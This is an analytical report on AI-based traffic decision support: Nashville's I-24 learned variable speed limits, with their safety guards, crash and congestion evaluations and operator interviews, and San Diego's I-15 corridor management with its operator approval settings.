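The state had planned to develop the system with data from the new signs and sensors. Supply problems delayed that equipment until June 2023, so the team used a simulator instead, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025).

The simulated road was a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of I-24 with a busy on-ramp. The system learned speed limits for eight gantries upstream of the ramp, while seven others stayed at 70 mph. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the motorway, enough to cause a jam where the ramp traffic merged. The flow then halved so that the jam could clear. Only 5 per cent of simulated drivers obeyed the signs, because the researchers expected low compliance on the real road. Those drivers also held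 up some of the vehicles behind them, so the signs affected more than 5 per cent of traffic.

Training took about 12.5 hours on one desktop computer. It used a version of PPO for several controllers at once, in which a second network evaluates each decision using data from all eight gantries. After training, each controller needs only its own five inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the second network used data from only one gantry. In the test closest to real conditions, that version failed to show 30 mph in slow traffic about 55 times per run, compared with 19 for the version that used data from all eight.

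The researchers then ran the policy on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound corridor, with 34 gantries and no further training. They repeated each of three tests ten times. The first had two bottlenecks and the others had one, with less traffic. The table shows results for the version with the 10 mph rule enforced:

| Drivers who obey | Speed variation, compared with no variable limits | Longest queue, compared with the earlier rules | Longest queue, compared with no variable limits |
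|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −58% | −14% | +29% |
| 50% | −63% | −59% | +140% |
| 100% | −63% | −45% | +306% |

Speed variation here means large differences in speed between neighbouring sensors, which indicate where drivers have to brake hard. The earlier hand-written rules reduced this variation about as much as the learned policy did, so the policy's advantage was shorter queues.

The abstract of *MARVEL* reports improvements of 63.4 per cent in safety and 58.6 per cent in mobility. Both figures match the test in which half the drivers obeyed. At 5 per cent compliance, the level the researchers chose for training, queues improved by only 14 per cent compared with the earlier rules.

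Queues were shortest with no variable speed limits. The simulation left out capacity drop, the fall in the number of vehicles a road can carry once a queue forms, so slowing drivers could only add delay. On a real road, fewer crashes might make up for the delay, but these tests could not show that.

The researchers also examined which inputs most influenced the policy's choices. When a controller switched the speed limit to 30 mph, the current speed and occupancy mattered most. In the zone where traffic was slowing, the limit at the next gantry downstream mattered more. This matches the intended design, but the analysis covered only five examples of each of six kinds of change, all from simulation.

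### The 10 mph rule

Earlier learned speed-limit controllers did not meet US traffic agencies' practical requirements, according to *MARVEL* (2024), a short Vanderbilt University notice about the research. On I-24, four rules outside the neural network enforce these requirements.

US road sign standards allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, so drivers can be shown 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. The penalty in the reward taught the policy to follow this rule most of the time, but in two of the three simulated tests the policy still broke it about once or twice per three-hour run.

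The deployed system therefore uses action masking, which removes forbidden speed limits before the policy picks one. A limit is forbidden if it is more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream. If that gantry shows 40, the choices are 30, 40 and 50. If it shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain, so the policy has the fewest choices just behind a jam. Masking eliminated the violations in simulation and made almost no difference to queues or speed variation.

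The gantries are about half a mile apart, so a driver approaching a sign showing 30 can first pass signs showing 60, 50 and 40, with the first reduced limit about a mile and a half before the 30 sign. The rule does not restrict increases, so the sign after the jam can go straight back to 70.

### Three safety guards

Masking limits what the policy can choose. The other three rules are safety guards, which change a limit after the policy has chosen it.

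The first guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of traffic. The traffic management centre required this so that it could explain the limits to drivers, although it rules out more ambitious ways of breaking up stop-and-go waves. The guard applies only to the lowest and highest limits:

- If the policy picks 30, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of 10 and shows that instead, without exceeding the 10 mph step. With traffic at 47 mph and 60 on the next sign downstream, 30 becomes 50. If the next sign shows 30, it becomes 40.
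- If the policy picks 70 while occupancy is high, the guard also rounds up the measured speed. With traffic at 42 mph, 70 becomes 50.

The guard leaves limits of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged, even if traffic is much slower or faster. It also conflicts with the reward when traffic moves between 30 and 35 mph. At 33 mph, for example, training penalised every limit except 30, but the guard raises 30 to 40. Some of its corrections may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from poor decisions.

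The second guard caps the displayed speed at each segment's maximum. The maximum is 70 mph on most of the corridor, but 65 or 55 on some segments. If the policy picks 70 where the maximum is 55, the sign shows 55.

The third guard removes a brief rise between two lower limits, which Zhang and colleagues call a bounce. A driver who sees 30, then 60, then 50 would speed up for half a mile, about 30 seconds at 60 mph, then slow down again. The guard replaces the middle limit with the higher of its two neighbours, so 30-60-50 becomes 30-50-50. It does not change a longer rise such as 30-60-50-40. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the formula with the lower neighbour, which would produce 30-30-50. The 2025 paper's version, with the higher neighbour, changes the limit less.

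The software runs masking and speed matching together, gantry by gantry from the downstream end. It then applies the segment maximums to all gantries and finally removes the bounces. As published, this order can leave too large a drop between neighbouring signs. If the first step gives two neighbouring gantries 70 mph, but roadworks have reduced the downstream one's maximum to 50 mph, the signs would show 70 and then 50. Removing bounces would not correct this 20 mph drop. Either the operator would have to lower the maximum in stages, or the centre's own software would have to catch the error.

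### How often the guards changed a limit

Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table shows what percentage the guards left unchanged, and which guard changed the rest:

| | Unchanged | Speed matching | Segment maximum | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gantries, westbound | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| All gantries, westbound peak | 78.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
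| All gantries, eastbound | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| All gantries, eastbound peak | 84.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Standard maximum only, westbound | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Standard maximum only, westbound peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Standard maximum only, eastbound | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Standard maximum only, eastbound peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The paper's figure of "up to 98%" covers only gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum, over the whole day. For all westbound gantries, the figure is 81 per cent. The difference comes mainly from six gantries near central Nashville with lower maximums. They make up 17.6 per cent of the westbound gantries, and the maximum guard changed 16.1 per cent of westbound decisions, so it must have been active there about nine-tenths of the time. The policy had learned to set 70 mph on an open road, and its training included no segments with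 a lower maximum.

These corrections are harmless, and leaving those gantries out gives a better idea of how often the policy's choices broke the other rules. (The 2024 paper counts four gantries with lower maximums eastbound, while the 2025 paper says there are six in each direction.)

The daily average also understates how often the guards corrected the policy in heavy traffic, when the signs mattered most. Traffic flows freely for most of the day, and 70 is then an easy choice. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5 per cent of decisions even at gantries with the standard maximum, or about 16 of the 120 decisions each gantry makes in an hour.

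Masking does not count as a correction in these figures. If the network would have chosen 60 but masking left it only 30, 40 and 50, its choice of 50 counts as the policy's own. The figures therefore do not show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without masking.

More importantly, the figures measure compliance with the rules, not the quality of the limits. A broken controller that showed 50 on every gantry, day and night, would give drivers no information about the traffic ahead, yet the guards would leave 100 per cent of its decisions unchanged. There would be no steps between signs and no bounces, the speed-matching guard does not act on a 50, and no segment maximum is below 55 in normal operation.

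A high figure shows that most of the policy's choices reached the road, so evaluating the system largely means evaluating the policy rather than its guards. The quality of the limits must be judged by outcomes such as correct warnings and crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14 per cent fall in crashes, but that figure covers only crashes where the signs showed a lowered limit or, for the period before the signs existed, would have shown one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the total number of crashes barely changed.

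### From open loop to live signs

Before the launch, the researchers ran the policy in open loop until 8 March 2024, feeding it live sensor data without connecting it to the signs. On 8 January, it produced lower limits ahead of several stop-and-go waves in the morning peak. It also responded to congestion from a crash at about 9.10 a.m., although its training had included no crashes.

Running the policy in open loop tests whether it can handle real sensor data, which is one part of the sim-to-real gap. It cannot test how drivers respond, because they never see the limits. If drivers slowed down for a sign and the radar measured the slower traffic, the policy might lower the limit again, but this feedback occurs only in closed loop.

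The policy is one module of a larger decision support system (DSS), and every new version of that software goes through the same stages:

1. Developers write and debug the new version with real-time data.
2. The version runs at Vanderbilt for about a month on live data, while the team monitors its decisions.
3. In acceptance tests, the team connects it to the traffic centre's software and checks its responses against a list.
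4. The version goes into production at the transportation department and controls the signs.

Vanderbilt keeps separate environments for development, testing and mirroring the live system. The department has one for demonstrations and one for production. The mirror lets the Vanderbilt team monitor the live version and investigate faults quickly without experimenting on the road. By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process.

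A month of testing is useful only if the policy stays the same afterwards, and a policy that kept learning on the road could drift from the version that passed. The Tennessee Department of Transportation writes that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios", which could mean that it changes while in use. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a policy taken from the simulator and refined through tested releases. An authority buying a similar system should settle in the contract whether the policy can keep learning once in use.

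### What operators can set

The DSS sends its limits to SmartWay CS, the software that the traffic centre already used to run its equipment. SmartWay CS checks that the limits break none of the rules and then posts them on the signs. This second check could catch an error in the guards or a corrupted message, but like the guards, it would pass a limit that followed the rules and was still unhelpful.

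Operators supervise the system without approving individual limits. They watch the corridor and record incidents and lane closures in SmartWay CS. They can also set a lower maximum for a stretch of road, for example during roadworks, and the policy's choices then take effect only below that maximum.

Operators can set a maximum to lower the speed limit when they see a hazard that the radar misses, such as debris on the road, but not to raise it when the policy shows 30 on a clear road. The speed-matching guard handles that case if the radar is measuring correctly. The centre also requires the same limit on every lane, so operators close a single lane with separate lane signs that show arrows and red crosses.

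The DSS posts speed limits by itself, but after a major crash it only recommends new signal timings for the roads that carry diverted traffic. The cities that run those signals confirm the change. Diversions are rare enough for people to consider each one, and a poor signal plan could block streets that belong to another authority.

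## Nashville's learned speed limits: what happened to crashes, congestion and operators' work

Three evaluations of the I-24 signs disagree about how much safer the road has become, and all three evaluators had ties to the project. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the policy, published their evaluation in March 2025. The Tennessee Department of Transportation issued its final report in July, and Stantec, the engineering firm that evaluated the system for the state, also managed the project. Gu and Han published the University of Tennessee's results in October in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025). They had state funding and describe themselves as part of the project team.

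The signs followed hand-written rules from their launch on 20 June 2023 until the learned policy replaced them on 8 March 2024, so results for the first year mostly reflect the hand-written rules.

### How often the signs warned of a jam

The best evidence on the learned policy itself concerns how accurately the signs warned drivers of slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues used I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of the corridor where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. From the camera data, they reconstructed the speeds of virtual drivers, with one starting in each lane every 15 seconds, and checked what each sign showed as a driver passed. The sign should have shown 30 if the driver's speed fell below 30 mph before the next gantry. A warning was false if the sign showed 30 but the driver stayed above 40 mph.

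| Controller and its input | Slowdowns with a correct warning | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned policy, camera speeds averaged across lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, camera speeds for each lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

Only the second row describes the live system. For the other rows, the controllers ran on recorded or live data without being connected to the signs. All four ran on the same traffic, from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, so the comparison is fair. The rules missed 25.6 per cent of slowdowns and the policy missed 11.4 per cent, so the policy more than halved the misses. The "14%" improvement in the developers' abstract is the difference in percentage points.

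Zhang and colleagues also scored the live policy against the radar readings it acts on. By that measure, it warned of 98.0 per cent of slowdowns, almost ten points more than when scored against the cameras, although 8.0 per cent of its warnings appeared false. An authority that checks a controller only against the controller's own sensors can easily miss short jams between those sensors.

The test covered seven westbound gantries between 6 and 10 a.m. The Tennessee Department of Transportation presents the test's results as figures for the whole first year of operation.

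### Nine minutes ahead of the log

To measure how quickly the policy responds to unusual congestion, such as the queue behind a crash, Zhang and colleagues marked 546 events by hand on radar speed charts from January to June 2024. On average, the policy responded less than one minute after the slowdown began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the earlier rules. The traffic management centre logged 337 of the events, on average more than nine minutes after they began.

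The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes this lead as a 90 per cent reduction in the time taken to warn drivers, but changing a sign and logging an incident are different tasks. The sign responds to slow traffic whatever the cause, and the next update can correct an error 30 seconds later. A log entry records a specific incident at a specific place, so an operator has to notice the slowdown, find it on a camera and work out what happened, and may send help before typing anything. The logged time is therefore when the operator finished recording the incident, which may be several minutes after someone noticed it.

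The timing also favours the policy because it starts when congestion appears in the radar data, leaving out the time between a crash and the first slow reading. The 546 events exclude crashes that never appeared in the radar data.

How quickly operators themselves find incidents is a fairer measure. The department reports that the centre's detection time fell by 7 per cent and the share of events it logged rose by 7 per cent. If detection used to take ten minutes, it now takes about 40 seconds less.

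### Fewer crashes with lowered limits, but the same total

Zhang and colleagues took crashes from the centre's log that had caused visible congestion and checked whether the nearest sign was showing a lowered limit at the time. For the year before the signs existed, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to see whether it would have lowered the limit.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
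|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's report repeats these figures, so it is not independent confirmation. In its headline, the U.S. Department of Transportation credits the AI system with the 14 per cent fall, but the learned policy ran for only 104 of the 366 days in the "after" year.

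Even for the signs as a whole, the 14 per cent drop in crashes is weak evidence of an effect. It amounts to about 190 crashes in a year instead of 221. If crashes happen independently of one another, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

The fall could also come from errors in sorting crashes into active and inactive. Putting 2.6 crashes a month in the wrong group, only 6 per cent of the total, would account for all of it. Errors of that size are plausible because the sorting for the "before" year depends on radar units that the state replaced in spring 2023. Gu and Han found that these old units often reported speeds far too high or too low near Nashville and Murfreesboro.

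The developers' abstract gives a larger figure, a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, but the paper never derives it. It probably comes from adding the 14 per cent fall in crashes with active limits to the 12 per cent rise in the others. Comparing the two changes is sound. If crashes with active limits had also risen by 12 per cent, there would have been 20.7 a month, and the actual figure of 15.8 is 24 per cent below that. But this result would apply only to crashes with active limits, which were fewer than half of those on the corridor.

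Safety may also have improved even though the crash total stayed flat. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, and if the centre logged 7 per cent more of the crashes that happened, the total would have risen with no change in safety. Adjusting for both leaves about 12 per cent fewer crashes for the same amount of traffic.

### Crashes missing from the records

Crash counts depend heavily on their source. Over about five months, between 5.30 a.m. and 10 p.m., the traffic centre's log contained 56 per cent of the crashes that the MOTION cameras detected, and the database of police-reported crashes contained 45 per cent. Thirty-six per cent appeared in neither. A small change in reporting can therefore look like a change in safety. If the police database captured 48 per cent of crashes instead of 45, recorded crashes would rise by 7 per cent even if the road were no more dangerous.

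The published totals do not even agree on the direction of change:

| Count | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic centre log, one year each | 504 | 508 | +1% |
| State, police reports, yearly average to June 2024 | 1,805 | 1,776 | −2% |
| State, police reports, yearly average to December 2024 | 1,811 | 1,679 | −7% |
| University, table of secondary crashes, two years each | 2,970 | 3,046 | +3% |
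| University, table for its crash model | 2,750 | 2,330 | −15% |

The last two rows come from the same report. Gu and Han do not explain why they differ, but they write that the state's crash databases have never been fully reconciled. MOTION was already recording in November 2022, so counting crashes from its camera footage before and after the launch might settle the question for those four miles.

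### What nearby roads suggest

The state and the university both compare I-24 with other motorways around Nashville, because crashes might have risen without the signs. The Tennessee Department of Transportation calculates that yearly crashes rose 13 per cent on I-65 south and I-40 east of the city but fell 2 per cent on I-24. The department attributes the 15-point gap to the new equipment, which would mean about 270 crashes prevented a year.

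This comparison is better evidence than the before-and-after figures alone, but it is valid only if crashes on the roads would otherwise have followed the same trend. Gu and Han show that crashes on I-65 had been growing since 2020. On I-24, they had already fallen from 1,502 to 1,468 in the year before the signs went live. Crashes also rose at different rates on the two comparison roads, by about 19 per cent on I-65 and 9 per cent on I-40.

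Gu and Han used a statistical model to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. Their comparison group included both of the state's roads and I-40 west of Nashville. The model allowed for differences between sites, changes over time and the tendency of unusually bad years to be followed by better ones. I-24 had 10.4 per cent fewer crashes with suspected minor injuries than the model predicted, 17.5 per cent fewer with possible injuries and 3.8 per cent fewer with only property damage. It also had 14.0 per cent fewer rear-end crashes, the type that queue warnings should prevent.

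The university's table lists 34 crashes with suspected serious injuries against a prediction of 29.3, which would be an increase, but reports an 18.1 per cent fall. A count of 24 would give that percentage, so the 34 may be a misprint. With either number, total non-fatal crashes are 6 or 7 per cent below the prediction.

The two comparisons make opposite assumptions about what would have happened on I-24 without the signs. The state assumes that the road would have followed its neighbours' 13 per cent rise, while the university's model predicts about 10 per cent fewer non-fatal crashes. Both find an improvement, which is mildly reassuring, but its size remains uncertain.

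### The months under the learned policy

The Tennessee Department of Transportation also compares each phase with the same dates in earlier years. Under hand-written rules, crashes fell by 18 per cent in the signs' first three months of operation and by 1 per cent from September 2023 to February 2024. Under the learned policy, from March to December 2024, all crashes fell by 16 per cent and rear-end crashes by 23 per cent. The overall fall was slightly smaller than in the first phase, so the comparison does not clearly favour the learned policy over hand-written rules.

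Gu and Han counted 1,543 crashes from July 2024 to June 2025, the first full fiscal year under the policy, compared with 1,503 the year before. The effect on the cost of crashes is also unclear. The state reports that this cost rose by $32 million, or 14 per cent, in the learned phase, and attributes the increase to serious injuries. But by the state's own estimates of cost per crash, three more serious-injury crashes would add less than $4 million, and one fewer fatal crash would save $13 million.

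None of the three evaluations isolates the learned policy's effect on crashes. The department did not want to deprive drivers of the signs by switching them off for a test, but it could keep them on and alternate weekly between the old rules and the learned policy. With about 1,700 recorded crashes a year, one year of alternating would be just enough to distinguish a 10 per cent difference in crashes from chance.

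### Secondary crashes

A secondary crash is one that an earlier crash helps to cause, often when a driver runs into the back of the queue. Zhang and colleagues report that these halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is too large a fall to be chance. Gu and Han count a crash as secondary if it happens within two miles of an earlier one before crews have cleared it:

| Fiscal year | Secondary crashes | Share of all crashes |
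|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 116 | 7.72% |
| 2022–23 | 97 | 6.61% |
| 2023–24 (first year of signs) | 78 | 5.19% |
| 2024–25 (learned policy throughout) | 96 | 6.22% |

On this count, the first-year fall was 20 per cent instead of 50, and almost all of it was reversed in the second year. Between the two years before the launch and the two years after, the total fell from 213 to 174, or 18.3 per cent, although the university's summary gives 13.8. The summary also attributes a drop from 7.72 to 6.61 per cent to the signs, but both figures date from before the launch.

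The definition of a secondary crash may exaggerate the improvement. If crews clear crashes faster, the period in which another crash counts as secondary gets shorter, so the number of secondary crashes falls even if the road is no safer. In the state's log, average incident clearance time fell by 20 per cent.

### Longer congestion

Gu and Han found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. On part of the westbound road into Nashville, queues last about an hour longer. Gu and Han think cautious settings in the speed-limit system are the likely reason. That would fit Vanderbilt's simulations, where queues were shortest with no variable limits.

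However, this finding compares speeds from the old and new radar units, so the change of sensors may account for some of the extra congestion. The university avoided this problem for travel times by using speeds from vehicles' location data. Average westbound peak times were 26.1 and 29.7 minutes in the two years before the signs, then 32.5 and 31.4 minutes in the next two. Traffic was already slowing before the launch, and it improved slightly in the year when the learned policy ran throughout.

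Growing demand is part of the explanation. Gu and Han report that westbound traffic grew by 10.3 per cent, but the daily totals in their table, 1.37 and 1.45 million vehicle-miles, show an increase of about 6 per cent.

The evaluations also differ on delay. The university reports that total delay rose by 36 per cent in the first year of the signs. The Tennessee Department of Transportation reports that the cost of delay fell by 4 per cent compared with the average since January 2021. The state counts delay only where traffic is at least 20 mph below free-flowing speed, while the university measures it against the usual speed for the road. Both findings could be right if mild slowing spread while severe jams eased, but neither evaluation tests this.

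### Whether drivers obeyed the signs

Gu and Han measured compliance in each lane from September 2023 to April 2024, mostly before the learned policy took effect. They appear to count a 30-second interval as compliant if average speed was less than 5 mph above the posted limit. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane, usually above 80 per cent in the next, and lowest in the fast lane. Drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those leaving in the afternoon.

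This measure overstates compliance because it counts drivers who are slowed by traffic rather than by the signs, such as a driver stuck in a jam at 15 mph under a sign showing 30. The state also treats a fall in average westbound speed from 64 to 61 mph as evidence of compliance, but heavier traffic would have the same effect. A better test would use MOTION to check whether drivers slow down after passing signs for 60 and 50 but before reaching a queue. Gu and Han recommend more enforcement during congestion.

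### Why one benefit-cost ratio is 4.98 and the other 1.13

Both ratios cover the corridor's freeway technology as a whole, including the gantries and sensors. The decision support system accounts for less than a tenth of the cost. Replacing the state's assumptions with the university's one at a time explains the gap:

| Change | Ratio |
|---|---|
| State's calculation | 4.98 |
| Service life of 10 years instead of 15, discount rate of 7% instead of 3.1% | 2.86 |
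| Leave out fatal crashes | 1.62 |
| Leave out savings in delay | 1.47 |
| Use the university's estimate of savings from other crashes | 0.92 |
| Use the university's lower project cost, $59.8 million instead of $74.5 million | 1.14 |
| Add running costs to the cost instead of subtracting them from the benefits | 1.13 |

The discount rate determines how much less a future benefit is worth than the same benefit today. A dollar saved ten years from now counts as 74 cents at 3.1 per cent and 51 cents at 7 per cent.

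Fatal crashes strongly affect the estimated savings because the Tennessee Department of Transportation values each one prevented at $13.2 million. Its estimate of one prevented a year accounts for 44 per cent of the crash savings, but depends on rounding. I-24 had 22 fatal crashes in the two and a half years before the launch, or 8.8 a year, and 8 in the year after. The department rounded 8.8 up to 9 and the comparison roads' 7.2 down to 7. Without rounding, the same method gives about 0.6 fatal crashes prevented, worth $7 million. A yearly count this small can easily change by two or three through chance, so Gu and Han had good reason to leave fatal crashes out.

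The university's ratio relies on the doubtful row for serious injuries. If the printed count of 34 is correct, serious-injury crashes are a cost instead of a saving, and the ratio drops to about 0.75. The savings from fewer crashes alone would then not cover the project's cost within ten years.

### Four operators and no count of overrides

The Tennessee Department of Transportation set three goals for operators' experience of the system: high satisfaction, a low percentage of recommendations changed and a low percentage ignored. It invited five staff members to interviews, and four responded. Only one, a morning-shift operator, answered the questions about the decision support system. Those questions covered September 2023 to 8 March 2024, when the system still used hand-written rules, so the published answers contain nothing specific about the learned policy.

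The operator rated the suggestions 5 out of 5 and said that the system routinely offered the expected plan. From this, the department inferred that operators rarely changed or ignored its recommendations. The interview did not cover how often they did either, and the report includes no count. An operator who accepted every plan without looking at it could have given the same answers. Speed limits do not need an operator's approval, so the inferred rates can apply only to other recommendations. The evaluation did not cover diversion routes, the most consequential of these, because construction on the parallel road ran late.

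In interviews, operators described how their work changed. An evening-shift operator set the display to show only signs with lowered limits, which makes an unexpected slowdown easy to spot. The morning operator said that staff often find a crash this way before the police receive a call. This method fails when the radar misses a jam, so staff still need to scan the cameras. The evening operator also complained that the software lags when many windows are open.

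Some of the operators' impressions differ from the records. The morning operator thought there were fewer crashes during the rule-based period, but police recorded 822, compared with an average of 827 in earlier years. The centre logged about 10 per cent fewer incidents of all kinds, so the workload may still have fallen. The operator also said that crews did not clear incidents any faster, but the average clearance time in the log fell from 333 to 267 minutes over the whole evaluation. Staff said clearances typically took 90 minutes or less, so the log's average probably includes abandoned vehicles or entries that nobody closed promptly.

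System logs could replace much of this guesswork if they recorded when each recommendation appeared, what the operator did, and when. Suppose operators accepted 190 of 200 recommendations in a month without changes. If 150 of those acceptances came within three seconds, few operators could have checked a camera first. Comparing the ten recommendations that operators changed with what then happened on the road would help show whether the changes were improvements.

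For speed limits, the logs should show how often operators lowered a maximum because of a hazard that the radar had missed. For incidents, they should record the times of the first lowered limit, an operator's first turn of a camera to the scene, and the log entry. The time between the lowered limit and the camera turn would show how quickly operators notice a problem, which the nine-minute figure does not measure.

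## Operators who approve machine recommendations: the I-15 corridor in San Diego

On Interstate 15 north of San Diego, a decision support system launched in March 2013 proposes a complete response to a crash or jam, and the agencies whose equipment would change can accept or decline it. In Nashville, by contrast, speed limits change without anyone's approval. The San Diego system uses rules and a traffic simulation to produce its plans, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but operators still have to decide within minutes whether a machine's proposal is right, as they would with a learned system.

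The corridor is 21 miles long, according to USDOT's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021). Caltrans, the state transport department, runs the freeway and its ramp meters, while the cities of San Diego, Escondido and Poway run signals on nearby streets. The San Diego Association of Governments, a regional planning body, led the project. Diversions move freeway traffic onto city streets, so the agencies had to agree on rules in advance.

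### From a slowdown to a proposed plan

Dion and Skabardonis (2015), in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System*, describe the sequence:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software compares traffic with what is normal for that day and hour. Police dispatch records and operators can also create an event.
2. An operator confirms the event. Its record includes the lanes blocked and how long the blockage should last.
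3. A rules engine finds out which signals, ramp meters and message signs are available, and combines them into several response plans.
4. A simulation predicts the next 60 minutes under each plan, and also with no response.
5. The best plan goes to every agency whose equipment it would change.
6. After approval, the software sends the commands. The cycle then starts again.

The rules allow bigger changes for worse events. A crash on the shoulder on a quiet Sunday might justify a slightly faster ramp meter, while two closed lanes at rush hour might justify signs that send drivers to Pomerado Road, a parallel street. To find a diversion, the software searches sideways from the incident and ranks the routes by congestion, distance and the number of signals it can control.

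For the prediction, one program estimates how many vehicles are travelling between each origin and destination, and another simulates their journeys. Each plan's score is the percentage by which it reduces delay:

score = 100 × (delay with no response − delay with the plan) / delay with no response

Delay is counted per person, so a bus with 40 passengers matters as much as 40 cars carrying only a driver. One incident near Westview Parkway was expected to block four northbound lanes for three hours. The system tested five plans. The best scored 0.29, and two would have increased delay by 5.20 and 3.87 per cent.

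The simulation was useful because it identified two harmful plans. But plan D's 0.29 per cent benefit is too small to take seriously. In the simulated Nashville network described earlier, travel times varied by 7.4 per cent between runs with identical conditions, though San Diego's simulation may vary less. An operator who sees only "recommended: plan D" can't tell that the plan is barely better than doing nothing.

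### One morning in Escondido

An incident occurred on I-15 in Escondido at about 8.30 a.m. on 25 March 2015. The system produced plans at 8.34 and again at 8.38, when it recommended a detour around the incident, with changes to signals and a ramp meter. The simulation predicted that this would reduce delay by 3.9 per cent. At the time, a plan needed a score of at least 7 to go ahead, so this one did not. A plan produced at 9.00 scored 1.4. The system produced plans at ten different times that morning, the last at 10.32, and none was implemented.

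If the plan had scored above 7, it would have gone to the agencies that ran the ramp meter and the signals. Once they approved it, the software would have sent the commands, then checked at the next interval whether to keep, change or end the plan.

The fall from 3.9 to 1.4 in 22 minutes shows how quickly a recommendation can go out of date. In October 2014, the project set 22 minutes as the minimum running time of a plan, to allow time to simulate a replacement and get it approved. If approval took that long, operators could be accepting a plan for traffic conditions that no longer existed.

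### Why few plans reached the road

Dion and Skabardonis counted activity in sample periods of one to two weeks. The simulation runs include those with no response:

| Period | Congestion events | Events that led to planning | Simulation runs | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 August 2014 | 33 | 26 | 311 | 8 |
| 8–14 November 2014 | 39 | 19 | 138 | 8 |
| 31 January–13 February 2015 | 169 | 63 | 311 | 8 |
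| 2–15 May 2015 | 166 | 39 | 209 | 6 |
| 30 May–12 June 2015 | 164 | 40 | 160 | 6 |

Over ten sample periods totaling 107 days between August 2014 and June 2015, 335 events led to planning and the system ran 2,115 simulations. Very few of the plans were used. Most scored between −5 and +5, always below the minimum score required for use. That minimum started at 25, fell to 18 and then 8 in May 2014, and reached 6 a year later. Some team members opposed lowering it further because frequent responses might disrupt normal operations.

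The first minimum of 25 per cent was unrealistic. Before the launch, consultants had simulated an incident that blocked four of the six northbound lanes for half an hour and three for another half hour. Changing the signals within 15 minutes reduced delay by 5 per cent. The simulation used different software and covered a different area and period, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but it gave little reason to expect 25 per cent from a typical plan.

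Drivers' habits also limit what a diversion can achieve. In a survey of regular I-15 users before the launch, 56 per cent of morning and 53 per cent of evening travellers said they would not take another route if the freeway became badly congested. About 9 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, so the true shares could be quite different.

The score also depends on the area included. A plan that saves 60 person-hours scores 6 if delay in the area totals 1,000 person-hours, but 3 if it totals 2,000. In June 2014, the team extended the area for the most serious responses to 15 miles upstream and 5 miles downstream. The larger area captured long queues better, but may have lowered the scores of some useful plans by including delay they could not affect.

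Some scores were wrong because of bad data. When an incident held traffic back, fewer vehicles reached the detectors downstream, and the state's detector database, PeMS, often classified the low counts as detector faults. The system then replaced the correct counts with historical ones, which made scores change suddenly. The team corrected this in November 2014, eight months after formal operation began. An operator could have seen the nearly empty road on a camera, but could not have told from the score that the simulation was using historical counts for it.

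### Modelled savings and missing field evidence

*Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* (Hardesty and Hatcher, 2019) summarises the independent evaluation of San Diego's system and a similar one in Dallas. In San Diego, total travel time fell by 250 to 1,300 person-hours per peak period when a plan was active. If 60,000 people travelled in that peak, each would save between 15 and 78 seconds on average.

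These savings come from simulation. The evaluators abandoned a before-and-after comparison because there were too few activations and too few similar incidents before the launch. They ran the simulation with the same software that the live system used to choose its plans. If that software overestimated how many drivers would divert, the error could affect both the recommendation and its evaluation. The evaluators found no clear effect on safety or air quality, and drivers did not switch to public transport as the project team had hoped.

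Hundreds of events led to planning, but there were few activations because most plans failed to reach the minimum score. This weakens the San Diego team's argument that few activations could be a good sign, since the aim is to keep traffic running smoothly. USDOT's case study argues more plausibly that the system was most helpful for unusual events such as major crashes and sporting events.

### When silence counts as approval

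In the system's first two months, operators received notifications but did not have to respond. For the next two, they practised authorising commands, but the software did not send them. Full operation was then scheduled for July and August 2013, but final tests lasted until February 2014. Dion and Skabardonis date the start of formal operation to March 2014.

Each type of equipment could have one of four approval settings:

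- unavailable
- available without approval
- available only if an operator approves before a timer runs out
- available unless an operator objects before the timer runs out

The project had planned to start with the third setting so that operators would review every recommendation. In March 2014, it switched to the fourth, which meant a plan could take effect while the operator was on the phone about another crash. Operators still received a request for approval, but in this report's terms the system had moved from approval to supervised automatic operation.

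The activity table does not include counts of approvals, refusals or time-outs, so it cannot show how many of the few active plans anyone had read. The 22-minute minimum running time includes the simulation, so it does not measure how long approval took. The evaluators had planned to compile how often recommended plans went live, but an authority would also need to record whether each approval came from a person or a timer.

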